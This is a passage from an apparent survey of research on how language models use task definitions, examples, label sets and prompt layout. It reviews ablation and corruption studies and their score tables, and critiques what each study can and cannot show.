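The metadata version replaced the definition with a form that gave the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and label set. It almost matched the full definition overall. It beat the definition on classification but did worse on generation, where the form gave only "generate free text" in place of a label set. Filling in such a form is much easier than writing a definition.

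Descriptions of the input seem to become more useful as models grow, although Yin and colleagues conclude that they are unnecessary. Removing them raised T5-Large's score from 47.6 to 50.0 but lowered the larger T5-XL's classification score by about 6 points. Yin and colleagues note the same trend for additional details. Their smallest model, BART-Large, provides little evidence on this because it scored 40.2 with full definitions, hardly better than the 39.2 from simple rules such as copying the input.

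Removing label information lowered the generation score from 41.2 to 35.5, even though generation tasks have no labels and their definitions had therefore not changed. Yin and colleagues do not explain this drop. The new score is close to the 36.0 of a model with no definitions at all, so the model may have learned to ignore definitions. Classification definitions without label information would have been of little use during training, and the model may have learned from them to ignore generation definitions too. If so, scores after retraining exaggerate how much information the test prompt has lost.

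### Label lists and label definitions

The label list and the label definitions help in different situations. Yin and colleagues divided the classification tasks by whether the same set of labels had occurred in a training task, and measured how much the score changed when they removed each kind of information:

| Information removed | Labels seen in training | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label list | +0.1 | −15.9 |
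| Label definitions | −13.2 | −6.1 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that label definitions help a model distinguish the different meanings a label can have across tasks. "Yes" may mean "the sentence is grammatical" in one training task and "the review is favourable" in another. A list of the possible answers is unnecessary if the model has already trained on many tasks with the answers "Yes" and "No".

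When a task uses new labels, the model's main difficulty is knowing which words to output. The two examples in the prompt can show at most two labels, so a task with six labels needs a list of them. New labels also tend to be more informative than "Yes" and "No", which may explain why their definitions mattered less. Yin and colleagues don't specify which model these figures come from.

### Deleting most of the definition

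The ablations depended on categories that people had chosen. Yin and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for removable text without using those categories. It starts from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones:

1. The model answers 100 instances of a task with the full definition, and the program records the score.
2. The program deletes a large phrase and tests the model again.
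3. If the score is at least as high as before, the phrase stays out, along with everything inside it. Otherwise the program restores it.
4. The program continues down the tree to smaller phrases until it has tried individual words.

If s(X) is the score with definition X, the program deletes a phrase p when

s(X without p) ≥ s(X).

In the cause-and-effect prompt, for example, it might first try deleting the whole sentence "You will read two sentences about an event." If that lowered the score, it might then try deleting only "about an event".

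The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The final test used another 100 instances of each task:

| Model | Share of text kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 52% | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| T5-Large | 34% | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| T5-XL | 41% | 50.3 | 53.1 |

T5-XL thus improved by 2.8 points after the program removed about 60% of the text in its task definitions. The remaining text was often ungrammatical and sometimes lacked even the task's main verb. It included 80% of the label definitions and 66% of the output content, but only about 33% of the input content. The program cut more from the definitions of generation tasks than from those of classification tasks. It often left only part of a label list, and the model could apparently infer the rest.

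This is good evidence that the models did not need most of the text. The improvement in score is less impressive, because the program used 100 solved instances of each task to choose the deletions. Someone with a new task and no solved instances couldn't choose them this way. A phrase may also seem useless only because the two examples give the same information, or because it concerns a rare case that the 100 instances don't include.

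### A fixed format for definitions

Yin and colleagues suspected that definitions were hard to use partly because many people had written them in different ways. They rewrote each definition as a triplet of input, action and output. For a task about rating places, the input is "a review about a place", the action is to provide a rating from "1 star" to "5 stars", and the output is that rating. They extracted the triplets with software and corrected them by hand.

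They also added a training stage called meta-tuning before the usual instruction tuning. The model sees two solved examples and the name of a field, such as "Task output", and has to write the contents of that field, so it practises inferring a task description from examples. This stage uses the same examples as instruction tuning.

The ROUGE-L scores on the 119 official test tasks were:

| Model | Full definitions | Triplets | Triplets and meta-tuning |
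|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.7 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| T5-Large | 47.5 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| T5-XL | 54.1 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

The total gain was 4.2 points for BART-Large and 4.0 for T5-Large, but only about 2 for T5-XL. Most of the gain came from the triplets. Yin and colleagues take T5-XL's smaller gain as a sign that larger models are better at finding the key information in ordinary prose.

The triplets are both shorter and more consistent than the original definitions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The triplets also leave out real requirements. In one task, where the model writes a question about a story summary, the definition requires characters' names instead of actors' names. The triplet has only the summary, the instruction to create an answerable question, and "a question". A model could follow the triplet perfectly and still break the original rule,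 and the mistake would hardly affect its ROUGE-L score. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the deleted details are unimportant to a user.

### Corrupting the prompt

Shivagunde and colleagues corrupted only the test prompt and left the models unchanged. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on ten datasets from Super-NaturalInstructions, eight for classification and two for generation. The complete prompt had a task instruction, four solved examples and an inline instruction after every input.

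The average scores below combine exact match for classification and ROUGE-L for generation. OPT-IML-Max is instruction-tuned, while GPT-2 XL and this version of Llama 2 are not.

| Test prompt | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | OPT-IML-Max (30 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 28.1 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| Examples and task instruction | 30.4 | 55.1 | 55.9 |
| Examples and inline instructions | 37.1 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
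| Complete prompt | 40.7 | 67.7 | 64.5 |
| Complete, with random words as instructions | 40.4 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| Complete, with unrelated text as example inputs | 41.7 | 67.6 | 50.5 |
| Complete, with random words as example labels | 3.7 | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| Complete, but no inline instructions in the examples | 13.3 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

GPT-2 XL performed almost as well with random words in place of the instructions as it did with real instructions. The two larger models performed about as well with random words as with no instructions. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the meaning of the prompt.

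Results for individual datasets suggest why random words helped GPT-2 XL. On the cause-and-effect task, the model was right 20% of the time with examples only and 50% with either real or random instructions added. Guessing between the two labels would also give 50%, so the added text probably helped the model produce a valid label but not choose the right one.

The untuned models needed examples. Four were tested with both kinds of instruction but no examples, and none averaged more than 3.3. The T5 model that Wang and colleagues trained on definitions scored 45.0 without examples, on a different, broader set of tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models depend heavily on instruction tuning to use a definition by itself.

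Inline instructions generally helped more than the longer task instruction. Shivagunde and colleagues attribute this to repetition. But the inline instruction also comes immediately before the answer, and on some datasets it contains the labels, as in "Are these two questions similar or dissimilar?" Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The last row of the table also has more than one explanation. In that row, the test input still had an inline instruction but the examples did not. Llama 2's score fell from 64.5 to 35.1, but restoring the inline instruction in just one of the four examples brought it back to 62.0. If repetition were the main cause, the second and third copies should have helped more. It seems more likely that the model needed at least one example showing that a label follows the question.

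Most models needed the labels in the examples to be real options, but not necessarily correct. Replacing the labels with random words reduced nearly every model's score to almost zero, presumably because the models copied the random words. OPT-IML-Max was the exception, scoring 46.5. When the labels were wrong but still real options, most models lost no more than 6 points, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 18.6.

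Shivagunde and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT (30 billion), the separators between parts of the prompt had the highest average weight per token, followed by the labels, while task instructions had less. This fits the other results, but attention is weaker evidence than the effect of removing text, because a token can have a high weight without changing the answer.

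### Newer models

Later ablations often find that a strong model can do without either the task description or the examples, but not both. Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*, tested this on Slovak news texts about migration. Their F1 scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Model | Full prompt | No task description | No examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 37.3 |
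| GPT-4o mini | 97.3 | 73.7 | 97.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.3 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 73.1 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 37.6 |

Harvan and colleagues conclude that task instructions are essential and examples are optional. This fits the results for GPT-4o mini, which lost nearly 24 points without the task description and nothing without the examples. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hardly needed the task description as long as they had examples. Each result comes from a single run on one narrow subject, so the small differences mean little, but GPT-4o mini's drop of nearly 24 points is far too large to be noise.

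This reveals a general problem with removing one part at a time. The measured contribution of a part c is

contribution of c = score with the full prompt − score without c.

If two parts of a prompt give the same information, removing either one alone can leave the score almost unchanged, even though the model needs one of them. Removing only the task description lowers GPT-4.1's score by 1.3 points, and removing only the examples raises it by 0.4, but removing both lowers it by 64.7.

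Social scientists have run similar tests on codebooks, the documents that tell annotators how to categorise texts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) used one for reports of political violence in Pakistan. Each of its 12 categories has a label, a short definition, clarifications, and examples of what does and doesn't belong. For instance, a clash in which one side is the police is normally a "violent political demonstration" and not a "riot".

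Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, had an F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook and did worse when Halterman and Keith removed parts of it. But it did better with the label names alone than with the names and their one-sentence definitions. Halterman and Keith see this as a possible sign that the model was not fully following the definitions.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same data and two others, on US protests and on policies in party manifestos. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, the test F1 scores were:

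| Information in the prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Codebook | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Similar solved examples | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Codebook and similar examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

For violence in Pakistan, the codebook did better than the label names, including with Mistral-7B, where the gain was about 0.10. This is compatible with Halterman and Keith's findings, because the codebook entries here included clarifications and examples as well as short definitions. Together, the two studies suggest that the gain came from the details about borderline cases. For protests, the codebook made almost no difference, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" are already informative.

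Solved examples did better still, but a program selected them for each text, whereas an ordinary instruction has fixed examples. The program searched thousands of labelled texts and put the 8 to 20 most similar ones into the prompt. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons that Mishra, Gupta and colleagues made.

They also tried choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model. On the test data, this achieved 75% of Mistral's improvement over the codebook for manifestos and 93% for violence in Pakistan. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking up the labels of similar texts, which requires labelled data. When definitions and examples disagreed about the labels, the examples strongly influenced the answer.

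Examples may seem less important for stronger models because those models have less room to improve. *PRIME* (2026) removed worked examples from the prompts of three models of increasing size, which were solving algorithmic problems. Scores fell by 11.7, 4.6 and 2.3 percentage points, from 83.8%, 94.3% and 96.4% with the full prompt. The examples had therefore eliminated 42%, 45% and 39% of the errors made without them, so by this measure they were about equally useful at every size. Specifying the answer format helped less, adding 4.6, 2.2 and 0.7 points, and mainly made the answers easier for a program to read.

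*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) tested prompts that an algorithm had improved section by section, and found that the task description mattered most. Restoring its original wording lowered the score by an average of 0.104 across five datasets, and by 0.28 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the response format lowered the score by 0.035, and removing the role section, which tells the model who it is supposed to be, lowered it by 0.029. The first two figures understate how much the model needed a task description, because that section was replaced with a worse version while the other two were removed entirely.

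An ablation can also make a part look meaningful when it isn't. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes prompts found by automatic search that improved a small model's reasoning score even though they were irrelevant to the problems. Removing any one component of these prompts lowered accuracy.

Examples can still be essential when they contain information the model can't get any other way. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) describes an agent that solves engineering problems about beams. With the complete prompt, it solved three kinds of problem almost every time. Without the examples of how to use the necessary software functions, its success rates fell to 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%.

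## Do models follow the instruction, or learn only the form of the answer?

Removing most of a task definition often did little harm to models from 2022 and 2023, which suggests a sceptical argument about instruction tuning. Suppose one model trains on real instructions and another on instructions stripped of their meaning, and both improve equally on unseen tasks. The second model can't have improved by using the meaning, so the meaning apparently added nothing to the first model's improvement either.

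The support for that last step is limited, because equal scores show only that a model doesn't need the meaning when it has everything else in the prompt. The model may still use the meaning when it is available and other clues when it isn't, as GPT-4.1 did when it lost either the task description or the examples.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference with prompts that no person would write for that task. They used more than 30 templates of five types:

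| Type of template | Text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that ...?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as ...?" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | Nothing |

With every template, the right answer was "yes" if the second sentence followed from the first and "no" otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned most of the models on 4 to 256 solved examples in one template. For GPT-3, they put 16 examples in the prompt instead.

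Every model learned about as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. Most models did better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading types, but GPT-3 did just as well with either misleading type as with instructive templates. Null templates usually gave much worse results, so the models weren't ignoring the added text.

Solved examples can identify the task regardless of the template's wording, so the tests without examples are more informative. The best model in these tests was T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. It scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates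 than with any other type.

The answer words had a larger effect than the templates. After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a model with 235 million parameters, by 22.2 points. T0 learned much faster from the irrelevant question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a relevant question with the answers "cat" and "dog". The models were therefore more sensitive to the meaning of the labels than to the meaning of the instruction, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that label information was the most useful part of a definition.

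T0++ scored 72% when the only added text was a complaint about inflections in Middle English, and Webson and Pavlick also found it hard to imagine a person doing the same. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave such prompts to people recruited through Mechanical Turk. With the same complaint, people scored 79%, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75%. People who see two sentences and a choice of "Yes" or "No" apparently assume they should judge whether the second follows from the first. A high score with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not evidence that a model uses instructions differently from people.

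People and most models responded differently to misleading prompts. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing. People mostly did the stated task. T0++ and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, tended to do inference anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied greatly from prompt to prompt. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people consistently answered that question, while GPT-4 consistently judged inference. Each misleading prompt had only five sentence pairs, so results for a single prompt are rough.

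### Wrong labels in the examples

Instructions also include solved examples, and a model might use these without learning how inputs relate to outputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in 16 examples with random ones from the label set. They tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. They ran each model in two ways, choosing answers either by P(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, or by P(x|y), the probability of the input given the label.

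Random labels lowered scores by no more than about 5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text did more damage, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. So did using random English words as labels, which lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label from the input. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the relation between input and label comes from pretraining. They expected the same to be true of written instructions.

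The averages hide some large losses. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentiment, and nearly 10 in classification when all the labels were wrong. Random labels are also a weak test. In a two-label task, about half are still correct, so they don't consistently point to any other rule. It is sensible for a model to treat them as noise and rely on the ordinary meaning of "positive".

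Reversing every label is a harder test, because the examples then show a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' normal meaning. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) did this with 16 examples per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. Small models' scores hardly changed. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples.

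In these experiments, instruction tuning improved the ability to learn a rule from examples. With the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned version of Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM beat the untuned version by 9.6 points. But tuning also made models rely more on what the labels normally mean. With reversed labels, untuned PaLM models scored as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell below chance.

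Reversed labels also affect smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversal usually made the results of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight reversed examples. Its accuracy on film reviews was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correct examples, so it followed the reversed examples about half the time. Those examples contradicted the prompt's instruction to classify the sentiment, so it isn't clear that a model should follow them.

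Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of labels, partly because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give direct evidence that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters can learn an arbitrary rule from examples. They studied three base models, which label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing up to twelve examples. They traced the process through the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens:

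1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the label after it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
3. About ninety heads in later layers find the labels stored with the same class and copy them to the answer.

To check this, Gao and Gao took internal values from a prompt with the two labels swapped and inserted them into the original prompt. In Qwen3-4B, replacing only certain values at the label tokens in nine layers produced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels themselves. When the labels were ordinary words, the same kinds of attention head carried the influence of the examples, while the influence of word meaning came from other parts of the network. This separation could explain why random labels do so little harm, because the model can still use the labels' ordinary meaning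 when the examples are uninformative. The experiments did not include written instructions.

The set of labels can matter more than Min and colleagues found. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At most 12% of their answers were right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had both labels. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models assigned 42% to 67% of the probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

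This result is strong evidence that models take their possible answers from the examples, but it doesn't show what they would do if given a conflicting instruction. Liu describes it as the examples overriding semantics, but a person who saw only nonsense answers, with no instruction, would probably give a nonsense answer too.

### Training without the definitions

These experiments mostly changed the prompts given to already trained models, or fine-tuned models on one task. Kung and Peng tested whether the sceptical argument applies to instruction tuning. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, using 10 to 800 instances per task, and compared it with versions trained on altered instructions.

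They first simplified the task definitions, keeping only the labels for classification tasks and removing the whole definition for generation tasks. For example, one classification task asks which of two sentences makes a story implausible, and its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." The prompts still had two correct examples, and each model had the same kind of definition in training and testing. The model with simplified definitions did almost as well as the one with full definitions on both classification and generation.

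Training with full definitions gave a slight advantage in classification as measured by ROUGE-L, but much of that advantage may have had little to do with understanding. One task asks what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers begin with "REFERENCE", followed by words from the text. Neither model got any of these answers completely right. But the full definition contains the word "reference" eight times, and the model trained with it gave that label 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model. This raised its ROUGE-L score on the task by 33.8 points.

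The two examples weaken the conclusion because they can convey a task as well as a definition can. This objection doesn't apply to a further experiment on T0, whose prompts normally have no solved examples. A 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 60.69 when trained and tested with simplified prompts, and 61.93 with the originals. However, T0's test tasks all involve choosing among given answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about text generation.

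Kung and Peng then kept the definitions but replaced the correct example in each training prompt with one that had the right format and a wrong answer. When they tested the models with correct examples, the replacement made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Wrong examples did lower scores when they appeared in the test prompt. The largest losses were mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". In such a task, the example shows which relation to use, and there is no label set to guide the model. So even these small models used the content of examples at test time. Wrong examples in training may do little harm because the model is also trained on many correct instances.

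Kung and Peng later repeated the experiment on definitions with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on varied instructions. Each prompt contained one solved example.

| Model | Definitions | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no further training | Full | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA, trained on the benchmark | Full | 59.19 | 48.80 |
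| LLaMA, trained on the benchmark | Simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, no further training | Full | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca, no further training | Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |

LLaMA scored only about 3 points lower when trained with simplified definitions than with full ones. But when Alpaca was tested without further training, simplifying the definitions lowered its generation score by 9.6 points, even though the prompt still included an example. Alpaca evidently used information in the definitions. Part of the loss could come from the unfamiliar prompt, since models often do worse when a prompt lacks a part that was present in training. Still, the result counts against extending the sceptical argument to models trained on a wide variety of requests.

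### Guessing from the label set

If the training instructions had so little meaning, the improvement must have come from something else. Kung and Peng suspected that the models had mainly learned which answers were allowed, so they compared the models with a program that picks a label at random. On a task with *n* labels, the program's expected score is 1/*n*, or 50% for two labels and 33% for three. It averaged 42.6% over the classification tasks.

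Before instruction tuning, T5 gave an allowed label in 27% of cases and the right one in 12.8%. After training on one instance per task, it gave an allowed label in 97% of cases and the right one in 43%, almost exactly what random guessing achieves. With 200 instances per task, it gave the right label in 52% of cases.

A simple decomposition helps to interpret these figures:

exact match = (share of answers in the label set) × (accuracy among those answers).

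Before training, 47% of the model's allowed answers were correct (12.8/27). After training on one instance per task, 44% were correct (43/97). The whole improvement therefore came from giving allowed labels more often, not from choosing among them more accurately. The small fall means little because the two percentages cover different sets of questions. Training on more instances did add some accuracy, since 52% is clearly above chance.

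An average equal to chance doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because it could have done well on some tasks and worse than chance on others. But a claim that a model has learned to follow classification instructions should be based on how far it exceeds chance, not on its improvement over an untuned model that rarely gives a valid answer.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. T0 scored below random guessing on these tasks, mainly because more than a third of its answers were outside the label set. Kung and Peng therefore used constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to the labels. In a cause-and-effect task, for example, a model that would otherwise explain its answer has to write "cause" or "effect".

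| Method | Answers in the label set (%) | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.7 | – |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 27.4 |
| T0, constrained | 100 | 51.3 | 27.4 |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.2 | 44.3 | 42.2 |
| Tk-Instruct, constrained | 100 | 47.1 | 42.2 |

Constrained decoding moved T0 from 10 points behind Tk-Instruct to 4 points ahead in classification. Much of Tk-Instruct's large lead in the original benchmark could come from having learned the answer format. But this Tk-Instruct had only 770 million parameters and 10 training instances per task, while T0 was probably the 11-billion-parameter version, because its overall ROUGE-L matches the score that Wang and colleagues reported for that model. The comparison shows how much format matters, but the models differ too much to tell which training method is better. Tk-Instruct kept its lead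 of almost 15 points in generation, where there is no label set to choose from.

Kung and Peng acknowledge two other limits. They tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and they studied only what instruction tuning adds, although a model may already understand instructions to some degree after pretraining. Work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) supports the second point. It found that instruction tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model. If a model has already learned in pretraining to judge sentiment and to understand a request to do so, tuning may only need to teach the form of the reply. The tuned model would then be following the instruction, even though tuning on meaningless instructions would work just as well.

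### Evidence from newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, with the clearest failures in smaller models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every example is correct but some differ in style from the test input. They gave models 32 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment and repeated the same instruction with each: "You are doing sentiment analysis. Only output positive or negative."

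They then edited the examples and corrected the labels to match. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" at the start of a sentence praising a film, and changed its label from positive to negative. When all 32 examples were edited in this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected.

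The instruction was clear and the examples agreed with it, so a model that relied on the instruction should have done about equally well in both conditions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models picked up a pattern from the edited examples, such as reversing the apparent sentiment, and applied it where it didn't belong. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as a statement about where the sun rises, lowered performance much less, so confusion about which task to do can't explain the drop.

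The difference was similar on hard logic problems. Adding distracting facts to the eight examples and shuffling the premises, without changing the answers, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Newer and larger models are evidently better at ignoring misleading features of examples. They may be following the instruction, but they could also be recognising the task from the test input alone.

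A stricter test uses instructions that conflict with a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models follow ordinary instructions well but often break counterintuitive ones, such as a strict ban on bullet points. As in the earlier results with misleading prompts, the model does what is usual for that kind of input. A correct response to an ordinary request is therefore weaker evidence of instruction following, since the model might have produced it anyway.

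*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions after removing the text of the options, leaving only the option labels and the instruction. A model that picked one of the labels should score at about chance. Models came close to this with numbers as labels, but scored only 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Scores below chance probably mean that the models often failed to give the valid label that the instruction required. How serious this is remains debatable, because someone faced with four empty options might reasonably object instead of choosing one.

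### When the input suggests the answer

A model can answer correctly without using the instruction if the input makes the task obvious. If the input is a passage followed by "What is the capital of Peru?", the answer is "Lima" whether the instruction asks for a short answer, a fact or the name of a city. Training on examples like this does little to teach the model to use instructions, and testing on them can't show whether it does.

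Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a way to measure this. Let X be the input, Y the output and I the instruction, and let p(Y|I,X) be the probability that a language model gives to the output when it has both the instruction and the input. The information that the instruction adds about this output is

log [p(Y|I,X) / p(Y|X)].

The difficulty is p(Y|X), the probability of the output when the instruction is unknown. In principle, it is an average over every instruction that someone might give for this input, weighted by how likely each one is:

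p(Y|X) = Σ p(I′|X) × p(Y|I′,X), summed over all possible instructions I′.

Nobody can list them all, so Kadasi and colleagues estimate the average from a sample. A language model reads the input, but not the output, and writes K other instructions that a user might plausibly give. Replacing the full average with the average over these gives the Task-Specificity Score:

TSS = log [p(Y|I,X) / ((1/K) × Σ p(Y|I_k,X))].

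Suppose that the true instruction gives the output a probability of 0.6 in two cases, and that there are four alternative instructions, the number used in the experiments. In the first case, the output has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 under the alternatives. Their average is 0.25, so

TSS = ln(0.6 / 0.25) = ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88.

In the second case, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with an average of 0.55:

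TSS = ln(0.6 / 0.55) = ln 1.09 ≈ 0.09.

The output is equally probable under the true instruction in both cases, so a filter that kept only probable outputs would treat them alike. But in the first case, the true instruction makes the output 2.4 times as probable as the alternative instructions do on average, while in the second it makes hardly any difference.

If the alternative instructions are implausible, the output will have a low probability under all of them, and the score will exaggerate the importance of the true instruction. Kadasi and colleagues therefore also tested a version called TSS++, which compares the true instruction only with the alternatives that make the output most probable. TSS++ also gives credit for outputs that are probable under the true instruction, because an output can be specific to an instruction without being a good answer.

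They used both scores to choose training data for three base models with about a billion parameters or fewer, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The data came from Alpaca, Dolly (another instruction collection) and 20 task types from Natural Instructions. When they kept only 5% of the data, a version of TSS or TSS++ gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and random selection was best in the other.

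The gains were small. At 5%, the best method beat random selection by an average of 0.70 on the main measure, the sum of scores on four benchmarks. That is less than 0.2 points per benchmark. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results would produce some gain even if none of them worked. The clearest success was Llama trained on 45% of Alpaca, where TSS++ beat a random selection of the same size by 6.1 in total, or about 1.5 points per benchmark, with improvements on all four.

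Even the larger gain doesn't show that the model had learned to rely more on instructions, because the inputs of all four benchmarks mostly make the task obvious. Three of the benchmarks were sets of questions, and the fourth was HellaSwag, the text-continuation dataset on which T0 had done much better without instructions.

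## How much do wording and layout change the result?

In early studies, the best and worst of ten layouts typically gave accuracies seven or eight points apart, and in extreme cases more than 70. The differences are usually much smaller when a language model judges whether each answer is correct in content. They remain large when an instruction sets an exact requirement, such as a number of words, and a program checks the output.

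Wording sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone expresses the same task in different words, such as "Is the second sentence a cause or an effect?" instead of "Label the second sentence as cause or effect." Layout sensitivity is how much the results change when the words stay the same and only the separators, spacing, capitals or option markers differ, as when "Input:" becomes "INPUT -".

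Wording and layout can affect a model's average score, its individual answers or its ranking against other models, and these don't always change together. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts. The average is the same, but if the model got 10 questions right only with the first prompt and 10 others right only with the second, 20 answers have changed. If a rival model scored 78 with the first prompt and 82 with the second, the ranking has changed too, even though neither model's average moved much.

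### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much layout changes models' results on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. They divided a layout into parts, such as the capitals in field names like "Passage", the separator after a field name, the spacing between fields, and the style of option markers. A program then combined commonly used values for each part, leaving out unnatural combinations. The instruction, the solved examples and their order stayed the same.

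For each task they tested ten random layouts and recorded the spread:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

The median spread was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, with one or five examples in the prompt. The headline figure of 76 points came from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and is an extreme case, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

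Testing more layouts can widen a spread but cannot narrow it. With 320 layouts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

One task asks whether a passage concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. With colons after "passage" and "answer", accuracy was 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Without the colons, it was 82.6%. But under a different scoring method, the layout with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%. So even a gap this large doesn't show that one layout is better in general.

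Most of the results above come from comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers. In the other scoring method, exact prefix matching, the model generates text freely and is marked correct if its output begins with the right answer. This method gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under it correlated with how often the model gave any allowed answer, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96. Many of the failures were therefore failures to answer in the expected form, as with the untuned T5 that Kung and Peng tested. Invalid answers can't explain the median spread of 7.5 points found by comparing probabilities, however, because that method considers only allowed answers.

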